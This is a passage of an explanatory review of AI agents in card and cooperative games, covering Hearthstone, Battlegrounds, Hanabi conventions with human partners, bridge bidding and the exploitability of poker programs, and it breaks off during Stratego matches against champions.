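A self-play agent has beaten a leading Hearthstone player from China, but in only six fair games and with a limited set of cards from 2015. The strongest recent result is in a related game, Hearthstone Battlegrounds, where TavernAgent reached a server's top 100 in 2026, but it trained against imitations of human opponents instead of copies of itself. A Magic benchmark and a Pokémon contest from the same year compare programs with other programs, not with strong human players.

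### Decks, rules text and new cards

In most collectible card games, players make important decisions before the game starts, when they choose their decks. A Hearthstone deck has 30 cards. With 270 cards to choose from, there are more than 10³⁹ possible decks, even if no deck contains the same card twice.

No deck is best against all others. Suppose that, between equally good players, a fast deck beats a slow one 60% of the time, the slow deck beats a defensive one 60% of the time, and the defensive deck beats the fast one 60% of the time. If 60% of opponents bring the slow deck and 20% bring each of the others, the fast deck wins

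0.6 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.2 × 40% = 54%

of its games. An average player can therefore get a good win rate just by choosing the right deck. If everyone else then switches to the defensive deck, the same player wins only 40%. A program that always brings one deck has the same problem as a player who always throws rock.

Many cards also have their own rules. *Causal Reinforcement Learning for Complex Card Games* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of Magic cards at more than 27,000. Publishers keep adding cards and changing old ones, so an agent can become outdated even if it never gets worse at the game it learned.

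One way to handle rarely seen cards is to give the network more than their names. TavernAgent's network also receives a list of each card's properties and a numerical summary of its rules text, which let it make a reasonable first guess about such cards. However, all of TavernAgent's results come from one version of its game.

### A Hearthstone agent that builds its own decks

In Hearthstone, two players use a growing supply of "mana" to play cards, and each tries to reduce the health of the other's hero to zero. *Mastering Strategy Card Game (Hearthstone) with Improved Techniques* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) trained an agent to build a deck and play it as one continuous task. The agent picks 30 cards one at a time, plays the game, and receives a reward of 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Training uses this reward to adjust both how the agent chooses cards and how it plays them. Most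 earlier work on a simpler game of this kind had trained one skill while keeping the other fixed.

The agent learned entirely by self-play and doesn't search during a game. To reduce the risk of cycling through the same strategies, it played about 60% of its training games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. Half the time, the researchers also chose the first one, two or four cards of a deck at random, so that the agent would practise with a wider variety of decks. This didn't raise its win rate, but its decks began to look more like those people build. One resembled "Flamewaker Mage", a popular deck from 2015, although the agent had never seen human decks.

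The agent did not learn to choose heroes well. Each hero has a special power and some cards of its own. When the agent could choose, it picked the same hero almost every time and played well only when both sides were hunters. The researchers therefore had it choose heroes at random. They also trained a separate network for each hero, which improved its results. The best version trained for 23 days on 24 graphics processors.

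In December 2022, the agent played a Hearthstone streamer who had once ranked in the top ten of the game's China region, which has an estimated several million players. The streamer ranked between 60th and 70th at the time of the match. The streamer could practise against a weaker version of the agent for as long as they liked, and earned five times as much for a win as for a loss.

The matches were best of five, and a hero that won a game couldn't play again in that match. The researchers' version of Hearthstone had only three heroes, so a player had to win a game with each to win the match. This prevented either side from relying on a single strong deck.

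The agent won both of its matches 3–0. A second version, trained to use information about the opponent's deck, also won twice, 3–1 and 3–2, but those matches weren't fair tests.

An equal player would win six games in a row only once in 64 attempts, so luck probably doesn't explain the agent's success. But the 95% confidence interval for its true win rate runs from 54% to 100%, and the test involved only one person. Oddly, the version with extra information did worse against the streamer. That version had trained for only 16 days and once wasted a healing card at full health.

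Xiao and colleagues call their agent "master-level", which is fair for this version of Hearthstone, which had about 350 cards and roughly followed the rules of April 2015. Returning to an old version put the streamer at a disadvantage, although the practice games reduced it. The match doesn't show that the agent could beat top players at the full game, with all its heroes and newer cards.

### How language models built TavernAgent

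Hearthstone Battlegrounds is an eight-player game that uses many of the same ideas as Hearthstone, but players don't bring decks. Each turn, they buy minions with gold from a random selection and arrange up to seven of them, which then automatically fight another player's minions. Losing a fight costs health, and the last player left wins. A game lasts about 15 turns, and each player makes around 450 small decisions. Players see only the leaderboard and the minions each opponent had when they last fought.

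In *Build, Don't Play*, Ma and Wang (2026) had language models do most of the research needed to create TavernAgent. Six research agents, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, divided the work. One chose the next problem, and the others built the simulator, designed the training, modelled opponents, tested new versions and connected TavernAgent to the real game. In 20 days, the agents ran about 10,000 experiments and produced 23 versions. The human researcher sent 418 messages, mostly to ask for progress reports or set goals.

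A much smaller neural network, rather than the language models, chooses TavernAgent's moves, taking about 0.03 seconds per decision. On a set of test decisions, TavernAgent was right 91% of the time, and the best language model, GPT-6 Astra, was right 63% of the time. Part of TavernAgent's advantage came from using the simulator to try out its options. When GPT-6 Astra could also use the simulator, its accuracy on short-term decisions rose from 62% to 97%, close to TavernAgent's 99%, but it was far too slow for a real game.

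The simulator, TavernGym, includes all 978 minions, heroes, spells and other objects in one version of Battlegrounds. It can run at least 190 complete games per second on a single processor core with simple scripted players. To check the simulator, the research agents replayed parts of TavernAgent's real games and looked for differences. Real games led to 184 fixes, including 46 to rules and card data and 73 to how the software represented the game to the network.

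The research agents also caught a serious error in a test of look-ahead search. The search appeared to raise the share of first places by 23.6 percentage points, but its simulations used the same random numbers as the game itself, so they revealed which minions would appear and how fights would end. The improvement disappeared when the simulations used new random numbers.

### Opponents copied from real games

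TavernAgent learned by PPO against seven opponents that made no decisions of their own. Each turn, the simulator gave every opponent a ready-made group of minions from a library, which the research agents had built from recorded games and statistics on top human players. The research agents then compared the library with the opponents TavernAgent met in real games and adjusted the training opponents' strength turn by turn. In a simulated test, a version trained with the adjusted library finished first 27.2% of the time, compared with 20.9% for one trained without the adjustments.

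TavernAgent's training isn't self-play, and Ma and Wang present it as an alternative. The agent learned from the results of its own games instead of imitating human moves, but human data shaped its opponents, which couldn't react to anything it did. Their inability to react is probably less of a problem in Battlegrounds than in poker, because fights are automatic and players have few ways to respond directly to one another.

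In one test, different versions of TavernAgent played each other in eight-player games. The final version finished first 26.2% of the time, about twice the 12.5% expected if all eight players were equally strong.

### Is TavernAgent better than the top players?

TavernAgent played on the public ladder, with a human entering the moves it chose. Its rating rose from 6,000 to 14,007 over 392 games, though not steadily. One version finished first almost twice as often as its predecessor in simulation but lost 1,310 rating points over 32 real games. Technical failures affected 18 of those games, and the research agents also found weaknesses in its early and middle game.

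By the end of the study, TavernAgent was rated about 15,000 and ranked in the server's top 100. Ma and Wang compared its recent results with those of the ten highest-rated players, using a website that estimates finishing places from rating changes. The table shows these estimates alongside Ma and Wang's own logs.

| Results | Number | Average place | First place | Top four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
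| All logged games without technical failures | 292 games | 3.22 | 16.4% | 77.1% |
| Latest five versions, without technical failures | 46 games | 2.37 | 32.6% | 91.3% |
| TavernAgent's last 20 website records | 20 records | 1.60 | 80% | 90% |
| Ten highest-rated players | 200 records | 2.34 | 59% | 81% |

Twenty records are too few to show that TavernAgent is better than these players. The 95% confidence interval for its share of first places is about 58% to 92%, which includes the top players' 59%. The margin of error for its average place is about 0.7, so its lead of 0.74 is also borderline. One of the ten players had an average place of 1.88, close enough to TavernAgent's that the difference could easily be luck.

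The website's estimates may also overstate TavernAgent's strength. In the logged games, the latest versions finished first about a third of the time, and luck can't plausibly explain a jump to 80%. These versions were also similar in strength when they played each other in the simulator, so a sudden improvement is unlikely.

A better explanation may be that one website record can cover several games. Suppose TavernAgent finishes second twice and gains 30 points each time. If the website records both games together, it might estimate one first place from the combined gain of 60 points. The rating changes fit this explanation, since TavernAgent gained about 64 points per record but only about 23 per game in the logs of its latest versions.

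Ma and Wang argue that the comparison is fair because the website treats everyone the same. But combining games could favour a player whose rating is rising quickly. Gains and losses are more likely to cancel out for top players, whose ratings rose by an average of only seven points per record.

TavernAgent may also have faced easier opponents than the top ten do. Ma and Wang found 29 of its opponents on the leaderboard, with ratings from 12,190 to 17,583 and a median of 13,294. If the ladder tends to match people with similar ratings, the top ten usually play stronger opponents than these.

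TavernAgent's top-100 place is better evidence than the 20 records, because it earned that place over hundreds of games against people. The ranking supports the claim that TavernAgent plays at expert level. Ma and Wang's stronger claim, that it plays at the level of the server's best players, is plausible, but more games against the same opponents are needed to support it.

### A self-taught bot for the Cyberpunk card game

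A bot for the Cyberpunk Trading Card Game is a purer example of self-play. The journalist Callum Self reports in *This Cyberpunk TCG AI has a 97% win rate* (2026) that it had won 6,999 of 7,202 games on Choombattler, a fan-made site for playing the game online. The site's developer says that the bot learned by playing millions of games against itself, that it never trained on games from the site, and that the site doesn't show it any cards a human player wouldn't see.

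The bot played too many games for luck to explain its record, but Self doesn't report how good the opponents were. After the bot dominated the leaderboard, the site removed it from the rankings and made it a "boss" that anyone can challenge for a badge, so the total may include many games against beginners and against people who lost again and again. Self, who writes about card games, also lost repeatedly. The record shows only that the bot is much better than the site's typical challenger.

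### Magic and Pokémon

The Magic benchmark from da Costa Cunha and colleagues uses 56 different cards and five fixed decks, so agents don't have to build their own. One agent learned by ordinary PPO, and another used PPO with a hand-designed model of what leads to a win, such as having more cards or stronger creatures. Both trained against fixed opponents, so neither used self-play.

| Deck | Wins with ordinary PPO | Wins with the added model |
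|---|---|---|
| Mono-Red Aggro | 67.8% | 70.6% |
| Boros Convoke | 57.2% | 53.3% |
| Dimir Midrange | 52.2% | 50.0% |
| Azorius Control | 20.6% | 25.6% |
| Domain Ramp | 20.6% | 12.2% |

The deck affected the win rate far more than the training method did. Mono-Red Aggro tries to win quickly, while Azorius Control mostly reacts to the opponent. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues suggest that reacting is harder to learn, but a low win rate could also mean that the deck itself does badly against these opponents. Having strong human players use the same decks would help separate the two explanations.

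All the agents beat random play, but hand-written rules did about as well with the fast red deck. The results come from only two training runs per agent and deck, with 30 games per opponent in each run, so the researchers treat them as exploratory. They report no test against strong human players.

The Pokémon contest was larger, but it also compared programs with one another. According to the Pokémon Trading Card Game AI Battle Challenge's *Is AI ready to take on The Pokémon TCG?*, teams could enter agents from June to August 2026. The agents played each other continuously on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, with 60-card decks from an approved list and ten minutes per player. Agents didn't have to build their own decks, according to the contest's *FAQ*, so people could build the decks for them.

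Judges chose the eight finalists from teams' written reports, considering the agent's stability and the idea behind its deck as well as its results, so the strongest agents weren't guaranteed a place in the final. Each finalist team wins $30,000, and the winner of the final gets another $50,000. The English schedule puts the final later in 2026, but the Japanese one allows for a date after the end of the year.

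cosmiccreature, in *Cosmic's PTCG Competition #1*, an account by an entrant who admits to having done badly, also describes the task as building a bot to play other competitors' bots. The organisers' published rules don't mention games against people, so the contest can't show how its winner compares with champions.

### Slay the Spire has no opponent

In Slay the Spire and its sequel, a single player builds a deck while fighting a series of enemies. An agent called Amber Eye reportedly won 90 of 100 attempts at a high difficulty, but that figure is unconfirmed.

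There is more evidence for the sequel. In *AlphaDefect*, Chen, Yu and Komiyama (2026) used PPO to train an agent for each of six characters. At the highest standard difficulty, these agents won 62% to 77% of attempts, depending on the character, and 68% to 80% with test-time search. They won 645 of 866 attempts in the released game on a public livestream. Human players won 11% to 20% of the attempts they uploaded to a community site.

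The uploads come from players of all levels, so this comparison doesn't by itself justify the "expert-level" in the paper's title. The paper does show how much an agent depends on knowing its cards. When Chen and colleagues removed the identities of cards, enemies and special items from one agent's input, it won none of 1,000 attempts, compared with 57.3% for the unchanged agent.

The game hides the order of the draw pile and what lies ahead, so players still have to plan with incomplete information. But enemies show their next move, and their later moves follow set patterns with some random choices. The agent never has to work out another player's hand, and no opponent can study its habits or choose a deck to beat it.

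## Can they play well with a human partner?

Self-play agents get close to the maximum score in the cooperative game Hanabi when they play with copies of themselves, but many do badly with other partners. Newer training methods largely fix this when the partners are agents trained separately by the same method. There is much less evidence about human partners, and the most detailed results come from an agent that also learned from records of human games.

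### How private conventions arise

A Hanabi team builds five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a shared hint token to point out all the cards of one colour or rank in a partner's hand. Each correct play earns a point, up to 25. The third mistake ends the game, and under the usual scoring the team gets zero.

Suppose two copies of an agent are still playing almost at random, and one happens to hint "red" slightly more often when its partner's leftmost card is playable. The partner scores more by playing that card after a "red" hint, so it does this more often, which makes the hint more useful. After many games, "red" means "play your leftmost card", even if that card is blue. A newcomer who gets the same hint learns only which of their cards are red.

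Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found an agent that hinted one colour to make its partner discard the first card. A separately trained agent took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes the same trick with the colour blue. In another training run, the hint could just as easily come to mean something else.

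### Near-perfect scores with copies

Ataraxos has the best published Hanabi scores. Sokota and colleagues ran 10,000 games for each number of players, with every player searching before each move.

| Players | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.654 | 77.53% |
| 3 | 24.863 | 89.90% |
| 4 | 24.852 | 88.40% |
| 5 | 24.410 | 58.05% |

Some deals make 25 points impossible, so there is little room for improvement. But Ataraxos played only with copies of itself, which shared its conventions and could predict its choices, so the scores don't show how well it would play with a person.

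These scores are also hard to compare with those of established human teams. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) notes that people playing online often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, which distorts the records.

### What happens when separately trained agents meet

Cross-play pairs agents from different training runs. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, agents paired this way scored barely above zero. Hu and colleagues reported a similar result in 2020 for SAD, a strong self-play agent at the time. It averaged 23.97 points with its training partner but only 2.52 with SAD agents from other runs.

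The paper explains the problem with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. They earn one point if they both choose the same one of nine levers, 0.9 points if they both choose the tenth, and nothing if their choices differ. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine better levers, since it can always match a copy of itself. But nothing distinguishes these nine levers, so two separately trained agents match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They would earn 0.9 points if both chose the tenth lever, the only one that stands out.

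### Other-play

Hu and colleagues' other-play method trains agents to look for choices like the 0.9 lever. In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable, so the training program shuffles their names separately for each player in every game. One player's "red" might be the other's "green". A code that depends on a particular colour then stops working, but a hint still correctly shows which cards have the same colour.

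The method raised SAD's cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and hardly changed SAD's score with its training partner. A stronger version of SAD, which also learned to predict whether each of its cards was playable, improved its cross-play score from 17.65 to 22.07.

Other-play doesn't remove every private convention. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works no matter how the program shuffles the colours. The programmer also has to know in advance which parts of the game are interchangeable.

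### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning limits what an agent can read into its partner's past actions. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, train the agent in levels:

1. The agent assumes that all past actions came from a player who acted at random. A belief network uses this assumption to estimate the agent's hidden cards.
2. During training, the program draws a possible hand from the belief network and simulates the next few actions from there. The agent learns from these simulations, in which its partner plays sensibly from that point on.
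3. Once training at this level is complete, the agent becomes the assumed source of past actions for the next level, and the process repeats.

At level 1, the agent can't learn that a "red" hint means "play your leftmost card". In the simulated hands, the leftmost card is no more likely to be playable after the hint, beyond what the hint literally reveals. The agent still learns to give useful hints because it expects its partner to act on that literal information.

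At level 2, the agent can also take into account why its partner gave a hint. Suppose the game has just started and the partner points out a single green card. Three of the ten green cards are 1s, so the card has about a 30% chance of being playable, ignoring the other cards in view. If a level-1 partner is three times as likely to give this hint when the card is playable, the chance rises to about 56%. Separately trained level-2 agents should all reach roughly the same estimate, because they start from the same level-1 behaviour.

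The table shows average two-player scores from *Off-Belief Learning*. The last column is for games with a network that imitates people from an online games site.

| Agent | With a copy | Cross-play | With the human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

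The SAD agents used a mixture of network designs, so their scores aren't exactly comparable. Level 1 agents can average almost 21 points without any conventions. Agents at later levels score about three points more and also play better with the imitator.

The score of 16.76 is still modest. In a later study, a similar but slightly weaker imitator averaged 19.72 when paired with a copy of itself, so the off-belief agent was probably a worse partner for the imitator than another imitator would have been.

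### High-entropy training

A simpler remedy is to give agents a larger bonus for random play during training, the kind Patwa tested in Big 2. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) uses a small game to explain why this works. Two players each choose A, B or C. They get 2 points if both choose A or both choose B, and lose 2 if one chooses A and the other B. If either chooses C, they get 1 point.

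In ordinary self-play, if one copy starts to favor A slightly, A becomes a better choice for its partner, and the preference grows until both always choose A. Another run may settle on B, and agents from the two runs then lose 2 points when paired. A large bonus for randomness keeps A and B about equally likely. Against a partner who chooses all three options equally often, A and B each earn a third of a point on average, while C earns 1, so every run learns to prefer C.

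After training, the researchers remove the randomness by making the agent always choose its most likely action. The next table compares PPO agents that have the same network design but were trained with either a small or a large bonus.

| Players | Small bonus, with copies | Small bonus, cross-play | Large bonus, with copies | Large bonus, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
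| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With two players, the larger bonus almost eliminated the gap in score between the two kinds of partner. With five players, a different network design raised the cross-play score to 23.59. Each setting had only four or five training runs, but the improvements are far too large to be due to chance.

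Forkel and colleagues also proved that, with a large enough bonus, an idealised form of training always reaches the same joint strategy, wherever it starts. That strategy isn't necessarily good, and the proof assumes a table with a separate entry for every situation instead of a neural network.

In one test game, a player sees a cat or a dog and can give up points to show it to a partner, who earns 10 points for naming it correctly. The player can also quit for 1 point. Agents with a large bonus learned to show the animal when that required giving up 3 points. When it required 8, they quit, although showing the animal would have earned a net 2 points. They quit because the partner chose too randomly during training for showing it to be worth 8 points. In Yokai, another cooperative game, agents scored as well with strangers as with copies of themselves only when the bonus was so large that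 they barely learned to play.

Ataraxos also trains with a pull towards random play, but Sokota and colleagues' main results don't include cross-play, so they don't show whether separately trained versions would play well together.

### How much cross-play proves

Most cross-play tests use agents trained with the same code and different random seeds. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked whether this makes the test too easy. They trained other-play agents for Yokai in 22 versions that differed in details such as network design and learning rate, and kept the 11 that played well enough. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so the usual test seems fair for other-play in that game.

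Pairing agents that learned by different methods is much harder. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), Siu, Peña and colleagues had a range of Hanabi programs play 125 games with each other. Level-4 off-belief agents averaged 23.9 with separately trained agents of the same kind but 13.5 with other kinds of program. An other-play agent's average fell from 23.0 to 16.4. One program in the pool played at random, which lowered all the averages, but the falls are still large. High cross-play scores show that one method leads to consistent conventions, which other programs and people may not share.

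### Hanabi games with people

Hu and colleagues' 2020 study included a small test with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. Two different people played each deal, one with each agent, so that neither agent had easier cards.

The teams averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, counting points even from games in which they made three mistakes. That happened in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 deals, tied on two and did worse on three, a difference unlikely to be luck. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random starting point, so that score greatly overstated how well it would do with people.

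The larger 2022 study by Hu and colleagues, which split players by skill, used an agent that learned partly from about 240,000 human games. A network first learned to imitate the human players. Search then produced stronger versions that still played in a human style, and the agent learned to play well with them. A penalty discouraged moves that people rarely make. During a game, the agent searched ahead to avoid serious mistakes in unfamiliar positions.

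Each of 56 people played one game with this agent and one with a human expert, without knowing which was which. Players could not chat, and a game with three mistakes scored zero. The table gives average scores with standard errors.

| Self-described skill | People | With a human expert | With the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 17 | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediate | 23 | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
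| Expert | 14 | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |
| Everyone, including two newcomers | 56 | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |

The evidence is weak for Hu and colleagues' conclusion that the agent outperformed human experts as a partner for this mixed group. The agent's overall lead is 2.6 points, with a standard error of about 1.9 if the two sets of scores are independent, so it could easily be luck. The experts' better results with each other could also be luck, though they make sense because many experts learn the same published conventions.

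In a second test, experts each played up to 20 games, alternating between this agent and a simpler one. They averaged 22.23 points over 113 games with the main agent, and 32% of those games were perfect. They knew which agent they were playing with and could get used to it, so the result reflects both how well the agent suited them at first and how well they could learn to work with it.

The simpler agent, which had trained directly with the original human imitator, averaged 23.19 points with it but only 16.73 with the 56 real people. It had probably learned to exploit the imitator's quirks. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) offers imitators as cheap, standard test partners for Hanabi agents. They make agents easier to compare, but this result is a reason for caution, because a high score with an imitator doesn't guarantee a high score with people.

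### What people read into a hint

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how much human partners rely on unstated meanings. For each card someone played, they used only the literal hints and the visible cards to calculate the probability that the play was a mistake. In 425 two-player games between people, this probability averaged 31.4%, but only 5.3% of the plays were mistakes. The hints must therefore have conveyed much more than their literal meaning, unless some players used outside information such as chat. The games came from a site whose community publishes its conventions, so casual players probably rely on them less.

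The researchers also analysed about 2,000 older games in which people partnered with one of three agents with hand-written rules, chosen at random by the program for each game. Two of the agents, Full and Intentional, chose hints to prompt specific actions by the person. The third, Outer, was designed to give informative hints.

Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possible cards across the person's hand, but people did worse with them. When people played a card immediately after a hint, the play was a mistake 30.8% of the time with Outer, 7.6% with Full and 8.3% with Intentional. People apparently took many hints as suggestions to play a card, even when Outer was only giving information. An agent can therefore confuse a human partner by being too literal, even without a private code.

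Fukushima and colleagues also applied their measure to off-belief agents. The gap between expected and actual mistakes grew from 1.6 percentage points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5, close to the 26.2 for human pairs. This suggests that the higher levels rely on unstated meanings almost as much as people do, but their meanings may differ from people's.

### Which partners people prefer

According to Fukushima and colleagues, Siu and others found in 2021 that people preferred to partner with agents that used hand-written rules rather than with learned agents, even though the two kinds had similar scores.

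The 2025 study by Siu and colleagues tested eight agents, including three levels of off-belief learning, with 241 people. The score that a person and an agent achieved together only weakly predicted how much the person liked the agent. The agent's scores with copies of itself and in cross-play were weak to moderate predictors. Better predictors included how varied the agent's actions were, how well it played with unrelated programs, and how often it made obviously good or bad moves, such as discarding a card it knew was playable. These are correlations, so changing an agent's behaviour in these ways might not make people like it more.

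Human preferences matter because people can refuse to play with a partner they dislike. But preference is separate from playing strength, so an agent that people enjoy playing with could still fall short of expert level.

### Bridge bidding with a human expert

Bridge partners face a similar problem, because a conventional bid helps only if the partner understands it. In *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding*, Lockhart, Burch and colleagues (2020) first trained their agent to imitate WBridge5, a hand-written bridge program, on a million deals. WBridge5 used Standard American Yellow Card, a bidding system that people developed and that is popular with casual partnerships, so the agent could learn human conventions without records of human play. The agent learned to predict 93.9% of WBridge5's bids.

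It then improved by search, dealing possible hands that fitted the auction so far, trying up to four likely bids, and simulating the rest of the auction. In these simulations, the agent's partner always bid like the original imitation of WBridge5. If the agent gave a bid a new meaning, this partner still responded to the old meaning and the pair scored worse, so the agent had little reason to invent a private code.

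Lockhart and colleagues also trained a version whose simulated partner was a copy of itself. This made it stronger when paired with itself but a weaker partner for WBridge5. Two copies beat WBridge5 by 0.85 IMPs per deal, compared with 0.56 for the first version. As a partner for WBridge5, it improved on another copy of WBridge5 by only 0.12 IMPs per deal, compared with 0.48 for the first version. Both versions were still better partners for WBridge5 than WBridge5 itself, probably because they had started with its bidding language.

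In the human test, one expert bid 32 deals, partnering both WBridge5 and the first version, which didn't search during the game. Their opponents were always copies of WBridge5. The expert bid each deal eight times, once in each of the four seats with each partner, and didn't know at the start which partner it was.

The researchers converted the score differences to IMPs, which reduce the influence of very large differences, and added the results from the four seats. The expert did better with the agent by 0.97 IMPs per deal, or about a quarter of an IMP per seat.

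The standard error was 0.76, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 2.5 IMPs per deal. If the two programs were equally good partners, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in five. With the same spread of results, a test would need about 154 deals, or more than 1,200 auctions, for an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.97 IMPs per deal.

The expert was also one of the paper's authors and had to ignore what they remembered from bidding the same deal before. The expert reported that the agent followed the agreed system and differed from WBridge5 only in judgement, bidding a little more aggressively when the opponents were also bidding. This supports the claim that people can still understand the agent's bidding. The test doesn't show whether the agent is a better partner than WBridge5 for experts in general, because it involved only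 one person and left out the play of the cards.

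## What happens when opponents play unlike the agent?

A self-play agent learns mainly from opponents that play the way it does, so a person with a different style can cause it two problems. A strong player may find a weakness in its strategy and exploit it repeatedly. The agent may also fail to punish a weak player's mistakes that a human expert would take advantage of.

Computed counter-strategies have exposed huge weaknesses in poker programs that other programs could barely beat. But champions who knew that the Stratego program Ataraxos wouldn't adapt to them still lost to it. A newer poker agent does adapt to weak opponents and wins about twice as much from them, but only in very small games and against scripted players.

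### Computing a counter-strategy

Measuring exploitability means finding the strategy that wins the most against a given agent. This is easier than finding a good strategy for the whole game, because the agent's strategy stays fixed. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) explain in *Approximate Exploitability* that fixing one player's strategy turns a two-player game into a one-player problem. The agent's choices become another source of chance, like the deal.

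In Leduc poker, which has only six cards, a computer can find the best counter-strategy in about 30 microseconds. Heads-up limit hold'em is just small enough for an exact calculation, but no-limit hold'em is far too large. For no-limit, researchers have to use a good counter-strategy instead of the best one, so its winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a simple method called local best response. It plays normal hands against a program, but it can look up how often the program would fold, call or raise with each of the 1,326 possible hands. At each decision, it does the following:

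1. It uses the program's actions so far to update the probability of every hand the program could hold.
2. For each bet it could make, it looks up how often the program would fold.
3. It calculates the average result of each bet, assuming that nobody bets again if the program calls.
4. It chooses the action with the best average result, or folds if none is above zero.

If there is no bet to call, the value of betting b chips is

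f × pot + (1 − f) × [w × (pot + b) − (1 − w) × b],

where f is the probability that the program folds and w is the probability of winning if it calls. Suppose the pot is 100 chips, the bet is 100, the program folds 60% of the time, and local best response wins 30% of the time after a call. The bet is worth 60 + 0.4 × (60 − 70) = 56 chips. If checking would win the pot 40% of the time, it is worth only 40, so local best response bets.

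### How much poker programs could lose

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the annual computer poker competition. The table shows how much local best response won from each, in big blinds per 100 hands. A player who folds every hand loses 75.

| Program | Won by only calling and folding | Most won when betting |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 105 | 506 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 72 | 479 |
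| Slumbot 2016 | 52 | 402 |
| Act1 2016 | 41 | 330 |

All four programs would have lost far less by folding every hand. The competition results gave no sign of this weakness. Slumbot came second and Act1 third in 2016, and the winner of each match among the top three won by less than 2.4 big blinds per 100 hands. Act1 was harder to exploit than Slumbot, even though Slumbot beat it.

Most of the losses seem to come from treating similar hands as the same. Local best response won almost as much, or more, against the two Hyperborean programs when it used only bet sizes that their strategies covered. But rounding unfamiliar bets can also cause large losses. Another program distinguished every hand but covered only two bet sizes. A perfect counter-strategy limited to those sizes would have won 9 big blinds per 100 hands, while local best response won 240 when it could use other sizes.

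Local best response can miss weaknesses in a program's play. Against one program, it lost 54 big blinds per 100 hands when limited to that program's own two bet sizes, although a perfect counter-strategy would have won. It also tends to bet too early. Against Hyperborean 2013, it won 62 big blinds per 100 hands when it could bet from the start of the hand and 506 when it had to wait until the third betting round.

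DeepStack, which solves a new subgame before each decision, did much better in the same kind of test. Its developers reported that local best response lost to it by more than 35 big blinds per 100 hands. This suggests that solving during play removes many weaknesses, but the test gives only a lower bound on exploitability, so it can't show that none remain.

The large losses also don't mean a person could win as much. Local best response is given the program's exact strategy for every hand, while a person has to work it out from the cards and bets they see. Claudico, a program of the same general type, lost only about 9 big blinds per 100 hands to four human specialists.

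### Learning to exploit a program

Timbers and colleagues used reinforcement learning and search to find a counter-strategy, instead of relying on the simple assumption about later betting, so their method also works in games other than poker. In a simplified form of hold'em, it won 99% of the maximum possible amount from a player who acted at random, compared with 65% for local best response. Against a player who always called, it won 69%, compared with 99% for local best response, whose assumption about later betting was exactly right for this opponent.

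*Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) introduces a method that searches a few actions ahead and assumes strong play after that. The method won 177 ± 14 big blinds per 100 hands from a newer version of Slumbot. Local best response won 139 ± 15, and a later version of Timbers and colleagues' method won 126.

All three figures again exceed the loss from folding every hand. AlphaHoldem and GTO Wizard AI won only 11 and 19 big blinds per 100 hands from Slumbot, because they played well in general instead of targeting its mistakes. A program can therefore lose by a modest amount in ordinary matches and still be highly exploitable. Conversely, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward agents that exploit those opponents'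 quirks but are easy to exploit themselves.

Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, tested Solly, a self-play agent, against both people and trained counter-strategies. Solly plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game with hidden digits instead of cards. In the smallest two-player version, a counter-strategy trained against a fixed copy of Solly won 56% of 1,000 hands. Five people who had played for high stakes on Wall Street won 52% of 100 hands, which could easily be luck.

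Each person played only 20 hands in that test, while the counter-strategy was trained for a million steps to find a weakness. A roughly even result against experts in a short match therefore doesn't show that an agent is hard to exploit. Self-play did make Solly harder to exploit. In the three-player game, counter-strategies won about 1 unit per round against an early version of Solly and about 0.25 against later versions, out of a possible 2.

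### Champions against a program that couldn't adapt

Ataraxos's matches against champions are the best evidence on whether strong human players can exploit a fixed strategy in a game with a lot of hidden information. Pim Niemeijer lost his Stratego series 15 to 1, with four draws, even though he had three weeks, earned more for each win and knew that Ataraxos wouldn't adapt. Max Roelofs, a three-time runner-up at the world championship, says margins between top players are normally very thin.

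Sokota and colleagues also arranged four 50-game series of Barrage, the smaller form of Stratego. The opponents were three of the four top-ranked players, each a two-time Barrage world champion, and they too knew that the program wouldn't adapt.

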